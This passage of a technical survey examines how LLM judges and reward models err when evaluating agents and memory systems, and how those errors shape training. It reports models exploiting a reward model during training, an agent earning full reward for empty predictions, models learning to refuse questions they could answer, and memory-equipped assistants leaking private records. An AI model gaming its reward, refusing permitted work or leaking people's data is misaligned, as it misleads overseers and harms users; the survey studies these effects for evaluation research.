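In the hotel example, a correction at step 2, 4 or 6 would have prevented the failure. Treating the earliest of these as the decisive step is a convention, and Chen and colleagues use a different one. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they count the step where that agent misses it as decisive. If the checker was supposed to compare every price with the hotel's page, the decisive step moves from step 2 to step 5, and the blame moves from the researcher to the checker. Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different fixes.

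Experts often disagree about which steps matter. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, while 56.1% were marked by only one expert. A shared definition of a single decisive step seems to help. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 on steps and 0.72 on agents before discussing their answers. Without a fixed rule, labels can be inconsistent. In TRAIL, Madvil and colleagues found that the same malformed tool call was blamed on the tool in two steps and on the model that wrote it in the next two.

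According to In and colleagues, judges score low on Who&When because only one answer counts as correct. They compared each model's ranking of suspect steps with a ranking that put the steps experts marked most often first. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Asking three models from different families once each raised the score on long logs to as much as 0.50, from the 0.44 that Claude scored when asked three times.

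Because this measure gives partial credit, a judge can score well without ranking the decisive step first. But a good score suggests that the judge's shortlist is more useful than its single answer, at least when a person will review the list.

### Testing an attribution by replay

A developer can test a judge's claim about which step caused a failure by replaying the run. The developer restores the run to the point just before that step, corrects the step and lets the agents continue. For example, if the judge blames step 2 and the agents still fail after the researcher's report in that step is corrected to €120 per room, step 2 was not decisive.

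Agents behave differently each time they run, so one success after a correction proves little if, say, 30% of uncorrected reruns succeed anyway. The developer needs to compare several reruns with the correction to several without it. When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun the system to check its diagnoses, step accuracy rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay differently. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs, without correcting anything, and measured how often it went on to succeed. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success after the first t steps, then the loss at step t is:

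Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

They call the step with the largest loss decisive. Measuring these chances took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then read the logs and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell most. At 66% of the steps they named, it didn't fall at all. A human annotator did only somewhat better, as the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 annotated steps that Shen and colleagues tested. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

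These results reflect less badly on the judges than they seem to, because Shen and colleagues define the decisive step differently from Zhang and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' measure compares the agent's action with what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose the researcher misreads the hotel's page at step 2 nine times out of ten, and the run succeeds whenever it reads the price correctly. Misreading the page then lowers the chance of success only from 10% to zero, yet correcting that step would save the run. A judge that named step 2 would be right under Zhang and colleagues' definition but could easily be wrong under Shen and colleagues'.

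The step where the chance of success falls most is also hard to locate. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance declined over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure, it picked exactly the same step only 28% of the time. The 66% figure is more reliable because they measured it directly, with at least 16 restarts on each side of a named step. Even so, with 16 restarts, a real fall from 35% to 25% would be missed about a third of the time.

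The experiment shows that these judges are poor at identifying where an agent should restart. Restarting at the best measured point would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge saw the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether fixing the named mistakes would have helped.

Replay isn't always possible. Even in a controlled coding environment, only 74% of the attempted runs could be reproduced, and prices on a live hotel site may change by the next day. When replay works, testing a correction to one named step takes far fewer reruns than measuring a whole run. It takes 32 reruns, 16 with the correction and 16 without it, which is about a tenth of the number Shen and colleagues needed.

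### How the errors combine

An explanation of a failure can be sound only if the run really failed and the judge named the right step. Suppose 85% of a judge's failure verdicts are right, and it names the right step in 50% of real failures. If the two are independent, at most 42.5% of its explanations can be sound (0.85 × 0.50). Out of 100 explanations, 15 would describe failures that never happened, and another 42 or 43 would blame the wrong step of a real failure.

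Detecting a failure and explaining it may not be independent, since a blatant failure is probably easier to detect and explain. If the judge named the right step in 60% of the failures it correctly detected, 51% of its explanations would be sound. The judge also has to give the right reason, and if it did so for 80% of the correctly named steps, the original 43% would fall to 34%.

The 85% depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the judge from the earlier worked example, with 80% recall and 85% specificity, also has 50% step accuracy. When 30% of runs succeed, 91% of its failure verdicts are right and about 45% of its explanations are sound. If a better agent succeeds on 80% of runs, those figures fall to 52% and 26%. A developer should therefore confirm that a run failed before asking for a cause or storing one as a lesson, especially since some judges will name a mistake in a run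 that succeeded.

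## How reliably judges score memory itself

In most tests of persistent memory for agents, the memory system processes a long history of conversations. A language model then answers questions using whatever the system retrieves, and a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Judging these answers is easier than judging an agent's run because the judge only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing.

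*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. In one chat, a user mentions listening to audiobooks on a commute of 45 minutes each way, and the question is how long the commute takes. Other questions require facts from several chats, the timing of events, or the latest version of a fact that has changed. Thirty are about something the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so. In the shorter of the benchmark's two versions, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens (word fragments) of chat.

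LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens, each between two people over many sessions. According to *RecMem* (2026), researchers usually ask 1,540 questions about single facts, facts spread over several sessions, dates, and facts that also require general knowledge. They leave out 446 trick questions with false premises. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of these have an empty reference answer, so a judge has nothing to compare an agent's answer with.

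### An audit of 5,068 verdicts

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, compared their memory system with others on both benchmarks. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with the benchmarks' official instructions. Three experts then reviewed every verdict, checked the original conversations when necessary, and decided by majority vote.

On LongMemEval, the judge scored 13 methods on 100 questions each and got 34 of 1,300 verdicts wrong. It rejected 18 correct answers and accepted 16 wrong ones. On LoCoMo, it scored 12 methods on 314 questions each and got 294 of 3,768 verdicts wrong, 293 of them by rejecting correct answers. The published scores imply that the judge accepted about 98% of correct answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones on LongMemEval, compared with 88% and 99.9% on LoCoMo.

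Many of the rejected answers differed from the reference only in wording. The judge treated "45 minutes" and "45 minutes each way" as different answers. It also failed to match phrases such as "last week" to the date in the reference, and it sometimes ignored a correct answer because the model had added that no exact date was given. The experts could see the judge's verdicts, so the true error rates could be somewhat higher.

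### When a one-sided error changes a ranking

If a judge rejects every wrong answer and accepts a share r of the correct ones, each system's reported score is its true accuracy multiplied by r. With r at 88%, a system that is 75% accurate scores 66%, and one that is 60% accurate scores 53%. Both scores are too low, but the systems are still ranked in the right order.

The order is safe only if r is about the same for every system. A worse system B overtakes a better system A when r_B / r_A is greater than the ratio of their true accuracies, θ_A / θ_B. On LoCoMo, r ranged from about 80% to 94%:

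| Memory system | Judge's score | Correct answers rejected | Corrected score | Judge's recall (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyMem (4B model) | 68% | 22 | 75% | 91% |
| NanoMemory | 68% | 13 | 72% | 94% |
| Plain search, 20 messages | 67% | 20 | 74% | 91% |
| Plain search, 50 messages | 66% | 25 | 74% | 89% |
| Mem0 | 45% | 35 | 56% | 80% |

NanoMemory scored slightly higher than plain search through the old messages before the correction and slightly lower after it. It was the only one of the 12 methods to fall behind another. Its lead over Mem0 shrank from 23 points to 16. The same model wrote nearly all the answers, so the differences in r may come from how each memory words its facts, such as whether it keeps "last week" or converts it to a date. LazyMem's corrected lead over plain search is about one point, or a handful of questions, which is too small to show that it is better.

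The judge made fewer errors on LongMemEval, and its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly balanced across all the systems together, but not for individual systems. It rejected five correct answers from the system MemT and accepted one wrong answer. For Mem0, it rejected one correct answer and accepted three wrong ones. Mem0 had led MemT by 64% to 61%, but correcting these errors put MemT ahead by 65% to 62%.

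### Other judges are too lenient

A different judge can err in the opposite direction on the same benchmark, by being too lenient. A common LoCoMo prompt, reproduced in *ERSkill* (2026), tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a judge used in published evaluations, by giving it deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8% of vague answers that stayed on topic and left out every detail. This leniency would favour a system that finds the right conversation but can't extract the fact.

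Judges do better on answers that nobody designed to fool them. In *REMem* (2026), people checked 100 LoCoMo answers and found that the judge had accepted 5 of 29 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 71 correct ones. *MemLens* (2026), a memory benchmark that includes images, used fixed rules to rescore 12,234 answers. Its judge was too lenient on 5.4% of them and too strict on 1.0%. Both judges were too lenient more often than too strict, so a developer can't assume that a LoCoMo score is too low just because the scores in Yu and colleagues' audit were.

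LoCoMo also seems harder to judge consistently. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), judges' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.89 on LongMemEval but only 0.68 on LoCoMo. Incomplete answers are part of the difficulty. When *A-TMA* (2026) allowed a "partially correct" label, a human and the judge agreed on only 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers. Many disagreements involved relative dates or answers that named the right thing but omitted a necessary detail.

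Some of the reference answers are also wrong. The penfieldlabs audit found errors in 99 of the 1,540 (6.4%), and Yu and colleagues found them in 19 of their 314 (6.1%). One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation refers to the car only as "this beauty", with a picture captioned as a red sports car. A better judge can't fix this, because it would apply the wrong reference more consistently.

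A score of zero may come from a badly formatted reply or a failed request to the judge rather than from a verdict. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) notes that its saved zeros may include such cases, and that the records don't show how many.

### Counting the harm that memory causes

Judges also decide whether memory has made an agent less safe, without a reference answer to compare with. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI office assistants build up memories from ordinary email. At intervals, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same test emails with and without it. A reply might, for example, reveal one patient's treatment to another. The researchers attributed such a violation to memory if the judge flagged only the reply written with memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

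The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model. A human checked its labels on 855 pairs of replies. Recall is the share of real violations the judge flagged.

| What the judge flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply without memory | 79 | 35 | 4 | 69% | 95% |
| Unsafe reply with memory | 175 | 112 | 2 | 61% | 99% |
| Violation caused by memory | 81 | 80 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

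The reported rate of memory-caused violations in these pairs was 18.8%, but the true rate was 9.5%, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues call their reported rates an upper bound. Comparing each reply with one written without memory doesn't remove the excess, because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe replies written with memory but only 4.5% of those written without it. It flagged one reply for leaking a student's records, although the assistant had sent them to that same student, and another for a patient's name that didn't appear in the reply.

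The judge's overcounting also varies by setting, which can hide real differences. The published precision figures imply that the judge reported memory-caused violations in 22% of the pairs from a medical practice and 23% of those from a university registrar. The human found them in 14% and 7%, so the registrar's assistant was about half as likely as the medical practice's to cause this harm.

The paper's main finding is that violations become more common as memory grows. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors can't explain this, because none of the kinds of error they found depends on the amount of memory. That is plausible, but a longer memory might also give the judge more material to misread. Counting the false flags at each memory length would show whether it does. Their second experiment is stronger evidence because it needed no judge. They planted unique strings as passwords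 in a coding agent's files and had a program search for them in whatever the agent wrote. Exposures rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, though each combination used only 20 test tasks.

### Stored, retrieved or used

Even when a judge correctly marks an answer wrong, the score doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose a user says in March that their commute takes 45 minutes, and in June that they have moved and it now takes 20. In July the assistant says 45. The system may never have stored the new figure, it may have stored it but retrieved only the old one, or it may have retrieved both and the answering model picked the wrong one. All three failures score zero, but a developer would have to fix a different part of the system in each case.

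Changing what the answering model reads can separate these causes. Yu and colleagues reproduce such a test from AMA-Bench, a benchmark of agent memory. The model scored 0.46 when it read the original passages, 0.27 when it read what a system called MemoryBank had stored from them, and 0.26 when MemoryBank's own retrieval step was added. For another system, HippoRAG2, the last two scores were 0.37 and 0.21. Most of MemoryBank's drop in score therefore came from storage, while most of HippoRAG2's came from retrieval.

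A developer has to remove the judge's errors before diagnosing a memory system, or they will look for faults that don't exist. The 4B version of LazyMem got about 100 zeros on LoCoMo. The judge was wrong about 22 of them, and nearly 20 more were on questions with wrong reference answers. The experts traced 24 of the other 60 to retrieval, 12 to shortening the retrieved messages, and 24 to the answering model.

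On most existing benchmarks, wrong answers come mainly from failed retrieval. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked four of these benchmarks, including LongMemEval and LoCoMo, and found that the system had retrieved enough evidence for less than a quarter of its wrong answers. They then built a benchmark in which the retrieved memory can mislead. In one example, a user says their school taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. Other tasks involve preferences that have changed or that don't apply to the current request.

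On this benchmark, 61–62% of the errors made by three memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem) came after the system had retrieved the right memory. When a preference had changed, A-Mem retrieved both the old and new versions 98.6% of the time, but it answered correctly in only 24.1% of those cases. Mem0 answered correctly 53.1% of the time when it retrieved only the new version, compared with 26.4% when it retrieved both.

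The 61–62% figure applies to questions designed to make memory misleading, and to Qwen3-8B, a small answering model. A-Mem's accuracy on changed preferences rose from 24.0% with Qwen3-8B to 73.4% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a better answering model may fix many errors that look like memory failures. But on factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still less accurate with the memory systems (56.3% to 63.4%) than with no memory (74.3%).

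### Finding the stage by inserting errors

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four stages: writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering. They inserted known errors into a memory of chats with text and images, then followed each error through to the answer. To separate the errors' effects from random variation, they also made harmless edits that only reordered the sentences in the same records.

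Replacing a fact with a plausible wrong value led to a wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for the harmless edits. The model quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. The false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did.

The model that had built the memory then tried to diagnose 247 of the failures caused by inserted errors. It named the right stage in 67% and recovered the correct answer in 62%. These scores were easier to reach because the model chose among only four stages and had up to five attempts, with feedback on whether its answer was right. About 130 of the inserted retrieval errors had led to wrong answers, so always blaming retrieval would probably have been right about half the time.

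False values were the hardest errors to diagnose. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two-thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record it had quoted seemed to support the answer.

Tracing natural failures was more reliable when the researchers knew the correct answers. Jiang and colleagues replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer became correct. This located the cause of 394 of 467 failures, and 62% of those began before the answering stage. In normal use, the model doesn't have the correct answers. When it checked all 1,711 answers without feedback, it corrected 94 wrong ones but made 44 correct ones wrong.

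### Remembering something false

LongMemEval and LoCoMo treat the conversation as true. If a user is mistaken about the length of their commute, a system that repeats the mistake gets full marks. MemSyco-Bench penalises an agent for relying on a user's false belief, but it doesn't assess whether the system should have stored that belief.

An agent's memory may also contain lessons drawn from earlier tasks, and these tests don't measure whether such lessons are true or useful. Suppose the agent saves the advice "take the cheapest rate" after the Lisbon booking, and the advice is bad. In a test of this kind, the agent would be asked what it had learned about choosing a room, and the judge would mark that answer correct. Checking the memory against itself wouldn't expose the bad advice either. As Jiang and colleagues point out, when every record and every earlier version contains the same wrong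 value, the value passes every check, so finding the error probably requires evidence from outside the memory.

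## Judge error compared with reward-model error

A developer can train a reward model to score an agent instead of prompting a judge. Scores from either can be used to train the agent. Scoring errors matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong.

### How a reward model learns

Many reward models learn from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training treats the chance that people prefer answer w to answer l as σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Bradley and Terry published this model of paired comparisons in 1952. The loss for one pair is

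L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

A reward model trained on comparisons has the same loss whether it scores two attempts 12 and 11 or 2 and 1, so no particular score means success. Suppose two attempts at the Lisbon booking both end in a non-refundable room, and a labeller prefers the cheaper one. The reward model learns from this pair that cheaper is better, but not that both attempts failed. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They trained reward models on people's choices between AI-built web applications, none of which had failed to build, so they had to add a separate penalty for failed builds before using the reward models to train another model.

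Comparisons can also teach a reward model to favour something that merely tends to accompany good answers, such as length. Chi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model to write web applications. One copy's reward model scored the code, and the other's scored only a recording of the application in use. Each copy scored higher on its own reward model, so neither score revealed a problem. But the copy trained on scores for recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its applications built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other copy.

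Other reward models learn from outcome labels, which record only whether an attempt succeeded. The model outputs a probability of success p, and the loss is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure. Each score can therefore be interpreted on its own. But the label covers the whole attempt, so a run that reached the right result through faulty reasoning counts as good from start to finish. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that training on such a run reinforces the faulty reasoning. The reward model also learns from mistakes in the labels. If the labels come from a rule-based check as strict as those on the web benchmarks, the model will probably learn to reject the same valid results.

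Step labels mark the first wrong step in an attempt. If cₜ is the model's probability that step t is correct, the log-probability it gives to step j being the first mistake is

log p(j) = log(1 − cⱼ) + Σ_{t<j} log cₜ

If the third step of a run is the first wrong one, the right answer is that steps one and two are correct and step three is wrong. A model that gives these steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct gives that answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.50. Later steps don't count, because it is often unclear what "correct" would mean for them.

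To avoid the cost of expert labels, some developers restart the model from each step many times and label the step by how often the model succeeds. Like Shen and colleagues' restarts, this measures how likely the model is to succeed from that step, so a wrong step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

### What a judge gets wrong instead

A prompted judge needs no labelled dataset, so it does not inherit labelling mistakes from one. Its errors come from its general-purpose model, its instructions and the evidence it receives.

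Gaps in a judge's knowledge can cause errors across whole categories of answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked judges for the probability that a short factual answer was correct. At a strict threshold, four judges accepted only 13% to 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, compared with 54% to 92% for present-day countries. The four judges came from different developers, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

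Judges also tend to rely on an agent's account of its own run, as in the energy-drink example. A reward model can learn to do the same if most of the confident runs in its training data succeeded. To reduce this error in a reward model, the developer can add labelled examples of confident failures, but with a judge the developer can only change the instructions or supply better evidence.

A judge's scores can be too coarse to be useful. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate written plans for coding problems against a detailed rubric, and it gave 573 of 600 plans the maximum score.

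### Results on the same items

Chi and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a reward model on 6,858 pairs of web applications. For each pair, a user had requested an application, tried versions by two anonymous models and voted for one. The reward model had 9 billion parameters and was trained on 20,160 earlier votes of the same kind. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the request, the code and a recording of another model using each application. The judge agreed with the users 69.1% of the time. The reward model agreed 70.2% or 70.8% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

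Sampling error alone is about one point either way on each score, so the reward model's lead is narrow. The evidence mattered more than the type of scorer, since the same judge scored only 65.6% when it had the code but not the recording. A trained model can also depend on the kind of evidence it learned from. Chi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on recordings of purposeful use did worse when given recordings of random clicking.

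Gadetsky and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter model as a prompted judge and as a trained reward model. Each version had to find the first wrong step in solutions to maths problems, or recognise that there was none. The trained version did better on all four sets of problems, with the largest gains on the hardest two. Its training used no human labels. The original model rated how plausible different error positions were across several solutions at once, and the reward model learned to pick the positions with the highest ratings. The gain therefore came from using the model's existing knowledge better. However, the prompted version was a weak judge, as it had to mark each step without writing out any reasoning first. A judge that reasons might have closed some of the gap.

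Han and colleagues compared the prompted judge described above with a trained reward model by using each to train a model to write plans, which a second, fixed model followed to write programs. Half of the reward was whether the program passed its tests, and the other half was the judge's or reward model's quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's chance of passing. The system solved 54.9% of coding problems with the reward model and 51.5% with the judge. The reward model had an advantage because it learned from ratings by a language model that could see the correct program.

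| Test | Prompted judge | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' votes on web applications | 69.1% | 70.2% or 70.8% |
| First wrong step, school maths (F1) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| First wrong step, olympiad-level maths (F1, Omni-MATH) | 26.6 | 39.8 |
| Coding problems solved after training with each | 51.5% | 54.9% |

The reward model did better than the judge each time, but the people who ran each test had also built the reward model. None of these tests involved judging whether an agent had completed a task, so they are not direct evidence about judging agents. Chi and colleagues checked 412 specific requirements in games, such as whether a player can stand on a platform, but they used only prompted judges. The best judge caught 71.1% of the broken requirements.

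Subramanian's test on web runs comes closer to comparing judge error with reward-model error, because its decision models resemble reward models. The best of them roughly matched GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Comparing a reward model's score on one benchmark with a judge's score on another wouldn't show which is more accurate, because the benchmarks contain different items.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict usefulness in training

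Most of the training experiments described here use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and a judge or reward model scores each attempt. GRPO converts each score rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + δ)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

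If all eight attempts at a task score 1.0, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that task, even if the judge scored all eight correctly.

Han and colleagues prove a related result for their own reward, in which test results also count. Let qᵢ be the chance that the program passes with plan i, q₀ the chance with no plan, and c a quality score that the judge gives to every plan. The expected reward is then

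0.5(1 + c)qᵢ − 0.5c·q₀

Suppose four plans have pass rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, q₀ is 0.4 and the judge gives every plan a 1. The expected rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The pass rates alone would give the same advantages, so the judge's scores have no effect. The results fit the lemma fairly well. The model trained with the nearly constant judge solved 51.5% of problems, and the model trained on test results alone solved 52.3%.

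Partial ties also lose information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The six equal scores account for 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so 53.6% of pairs are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so each of the six gets an advantage of 0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. Training will steer the model away from the worst attempt, but it can't favour the best of the six over the other five.

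Finer scores can be more useful even when they are less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, and training with them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. Many of the differences were small. Stronger language models supplied both the correct labels and the final grades, so people might have ranked the trained models differently.

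Accuracy can also fail to help when it measures the wrong thing. On held-out maths problems, Han and colleagues' reward model scored sound reasoning above reasoning with an inserted error 99% of the time. Yet when they added its score to the test results for coding, the system solved 51.6% of problems, slightly fewer than with test results alone. The score helped only when they multiplied it by how much each plan improved the results of the model that followed it, because a plan can read well without helping that model.

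An accuracy test also doesn't measure how well a reward model resists gaming. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised reward model with one trained on human step labels. The two were almost equally accurate at choosing the best of eight answers, at 60.1% and 60.0% correct. But when they were used as rewards in training, a 7-billion-parameter maths model learned to exploit the supervised reward model within 50 steps, and a smaller maths model did so after several hundred. Neither exploited the unsupervised reward model by the end of training. After training with it, the smaller model averaged 47.3% on three maths tests, compared with 43.2% after training on checked final answers. A third model, which had no special maths training, exploited both reward models. It isn't clear why the unsupervised one was more resistant.

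### What a model learns from a judge's mistakes

Yue and Vance studied how a judge's mistakes affect a model's responses to questions it never saw in training. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

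One judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, had a strict threshold of about 0.98, because with a lenient one the models learned to answer every question. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 0.96 probability of being correct. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. The Llama model being trained answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

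After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about the capitals of former states that it had previously answered correctly. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training hadn't erased most of those answers.

To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the 12 that mattered. The model refused 31% of the former-state capitals it knew with none of the 12 rejected, 85% with four rejected, and 97% with all 12 rejected. With a more lenient list, which accepted about as many answers as an answer key would, the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

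Wrongly accepted answers had a much narrower effect. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the student had mostly memorised wrong answers to specific questions. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either. Even a far stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

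The model can apply a pattern in the verdicts to new questions if the pattern depends on the kind of question or the form of the answer, but it can't apply the judge's knowledge of one particular answer that way. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the models gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

The relative harm of false passes and false failures depends on how a developer uses the judge's scores. A false failure does little harm if the scores are only used to filter training examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes a correct behaviour less likely, and if the false failures share a visible feature, the harm can extend to every task with that feature.

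The usual measures didn't reveal the problem. Models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections. Only a breakdown by category showed the difference. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, so adding judges didn't help.

Answer keys can do similar harm. On one set of questions, 37% to 39% of correct answers were marked wrong because their wording differed from the key. These false rejections affected all kinds of question, and in four of six runs the Qwen model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. A rule-based check that rejects many valid results could therefore be as risky a reward as a strict judge.

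A simpler method avoided most of these losses. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the answer key if at least 20 agreed. Models trained this way, without a judge or labels, scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the real answer key. They refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they knew. The method works for short answers that a program can compare, but it is harder to apply to agents because two successful runs can look completely different.

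It isn't known whether agents learn to avoid whole kinds of task in this way. Many agents can declare a task impossible, which resembles saying "I don't know". The phone judges built on GPT-5-mini sometimes rejected successes because the agent's change left no visible trace, and an agent trained with such a judge might learn to give up on tasks that involve changes like these. But Yue and Vance's models earned half a point for declining to answer, and an agent that earns nothing for giving up has less reason to do so.

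### A judge that rewarded empty predictions

Training can also lead a model to give uninformative answers that a judge accepts. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to predict what they would observe after each action. A judge compared each prediction with the actual observation and was supposed to give full marks only if the prediction included all the important information. In one household task, an agent went to a kitchen counter and predicted only that the next observation would describe what was on the counter, without naming any objects. The judge gave this prediction full marks.

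The judge had 235 billion parameters, compared with the agent's 7 billion, and was given the correct answer, so neither a weak model nor missing evidence explains the error.

The paper compared this judge with a much simpler reward based on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so a program can measure how similar two texts are. A prediction passed if it was similar enough to the actual observation. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed after training with each reward.

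| Reward for predictions | Household tasks | Customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge, pass or fail | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Text similarity, pass or fail | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Training with the judge barely helped, and on the household tasks the finer scores made the agent much worse than no training. Zhang and colleagues found that finer scores usually helped, but partial credit also gives a model more ways to earn reward for a poor answer. The experiment compared the judge with a fixed measure of similarity, so it doesn't show that a trained reward model would have done better than the judge.

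### Choosing between them

The choice between a judge and a reward model depends first on how much labelled data the developer has from the same kind of task. Chi and colleagues needed about 20,000 votes to train a reward model that beat a prompted judge by one or two points. A developer with a few hundred labelled runs should probably use them to test a judge and correct its reported rates. The unsupervised method needs no labels and took about five and a half hours on eight high-end chips. However, the evidence for it comes from maths, where each step is a line of text rather than a click on a changing website.

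Whether a judge or a reward model is cheaper depends on how many scores the developer needs. A judge costs nothing to train, but the developer pays for every call. One of Yue and Vance's short training runs could require 30,720 calls. Mohammadi's judge took 10.4 seconds to read a customer-support run. At that speed, the calls would take about 89 hours if they ran one after another. A small reward model is likely to be cheaper at this scale, though its training labels may cost more than the judge calls it saves.

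A reward model that outputs only a number isn't enough if the developer needs an explanation, for instance before an agent stores a lesson in memory. A judge can supply one, but the order in which it gives its verdict and explanation matters. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave the verdict before explaining it produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings. A small judge may do better this way because a mistaken explanation can't influence a verdict it has already given.

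The last consideration is how hard the agent will be pushed to raise its score. Reporting a success rate puts no pressure on an agent that never trains on the verdicts. Choosing the best of several attempts applies some pressure, and judges performed well under it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The judges' choices beat a single attempt by 7.8 points with four attempts and 17.2 points with 40, as graded by a separate model. Reinforcement learning applies far more pressure, and both judges and reward models have failed under it.

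A developer who trains an agent this way should keep some tasks whose outcomes can be checked reliably, and stop training if the reward rises while success on those tasks doesn't. It also helps to run the judge on confirmed successes before training and count its rejections by type of task. If it rejects most successes of one type, the developer should fix the judge or leave those tasks out, because the agent's overall success rate may not show the loss.

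## When a judge's verdict decides what is remembered

An agent with a persistent memory can also learn from a judge's verdicts without any training, because the verdict on one task determines what text the agent reads before a later task. ReasoningBank uses this kind of memory and tests how much the judge's accuracy matters.

### One task at a time

The memory starts empty. Ouyang and colleagues give the agent a series of tasks and go through the same five steps for each:

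1. The system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task.
2. The agent attempts the new task, with a limit of 30 steps on web tasks.
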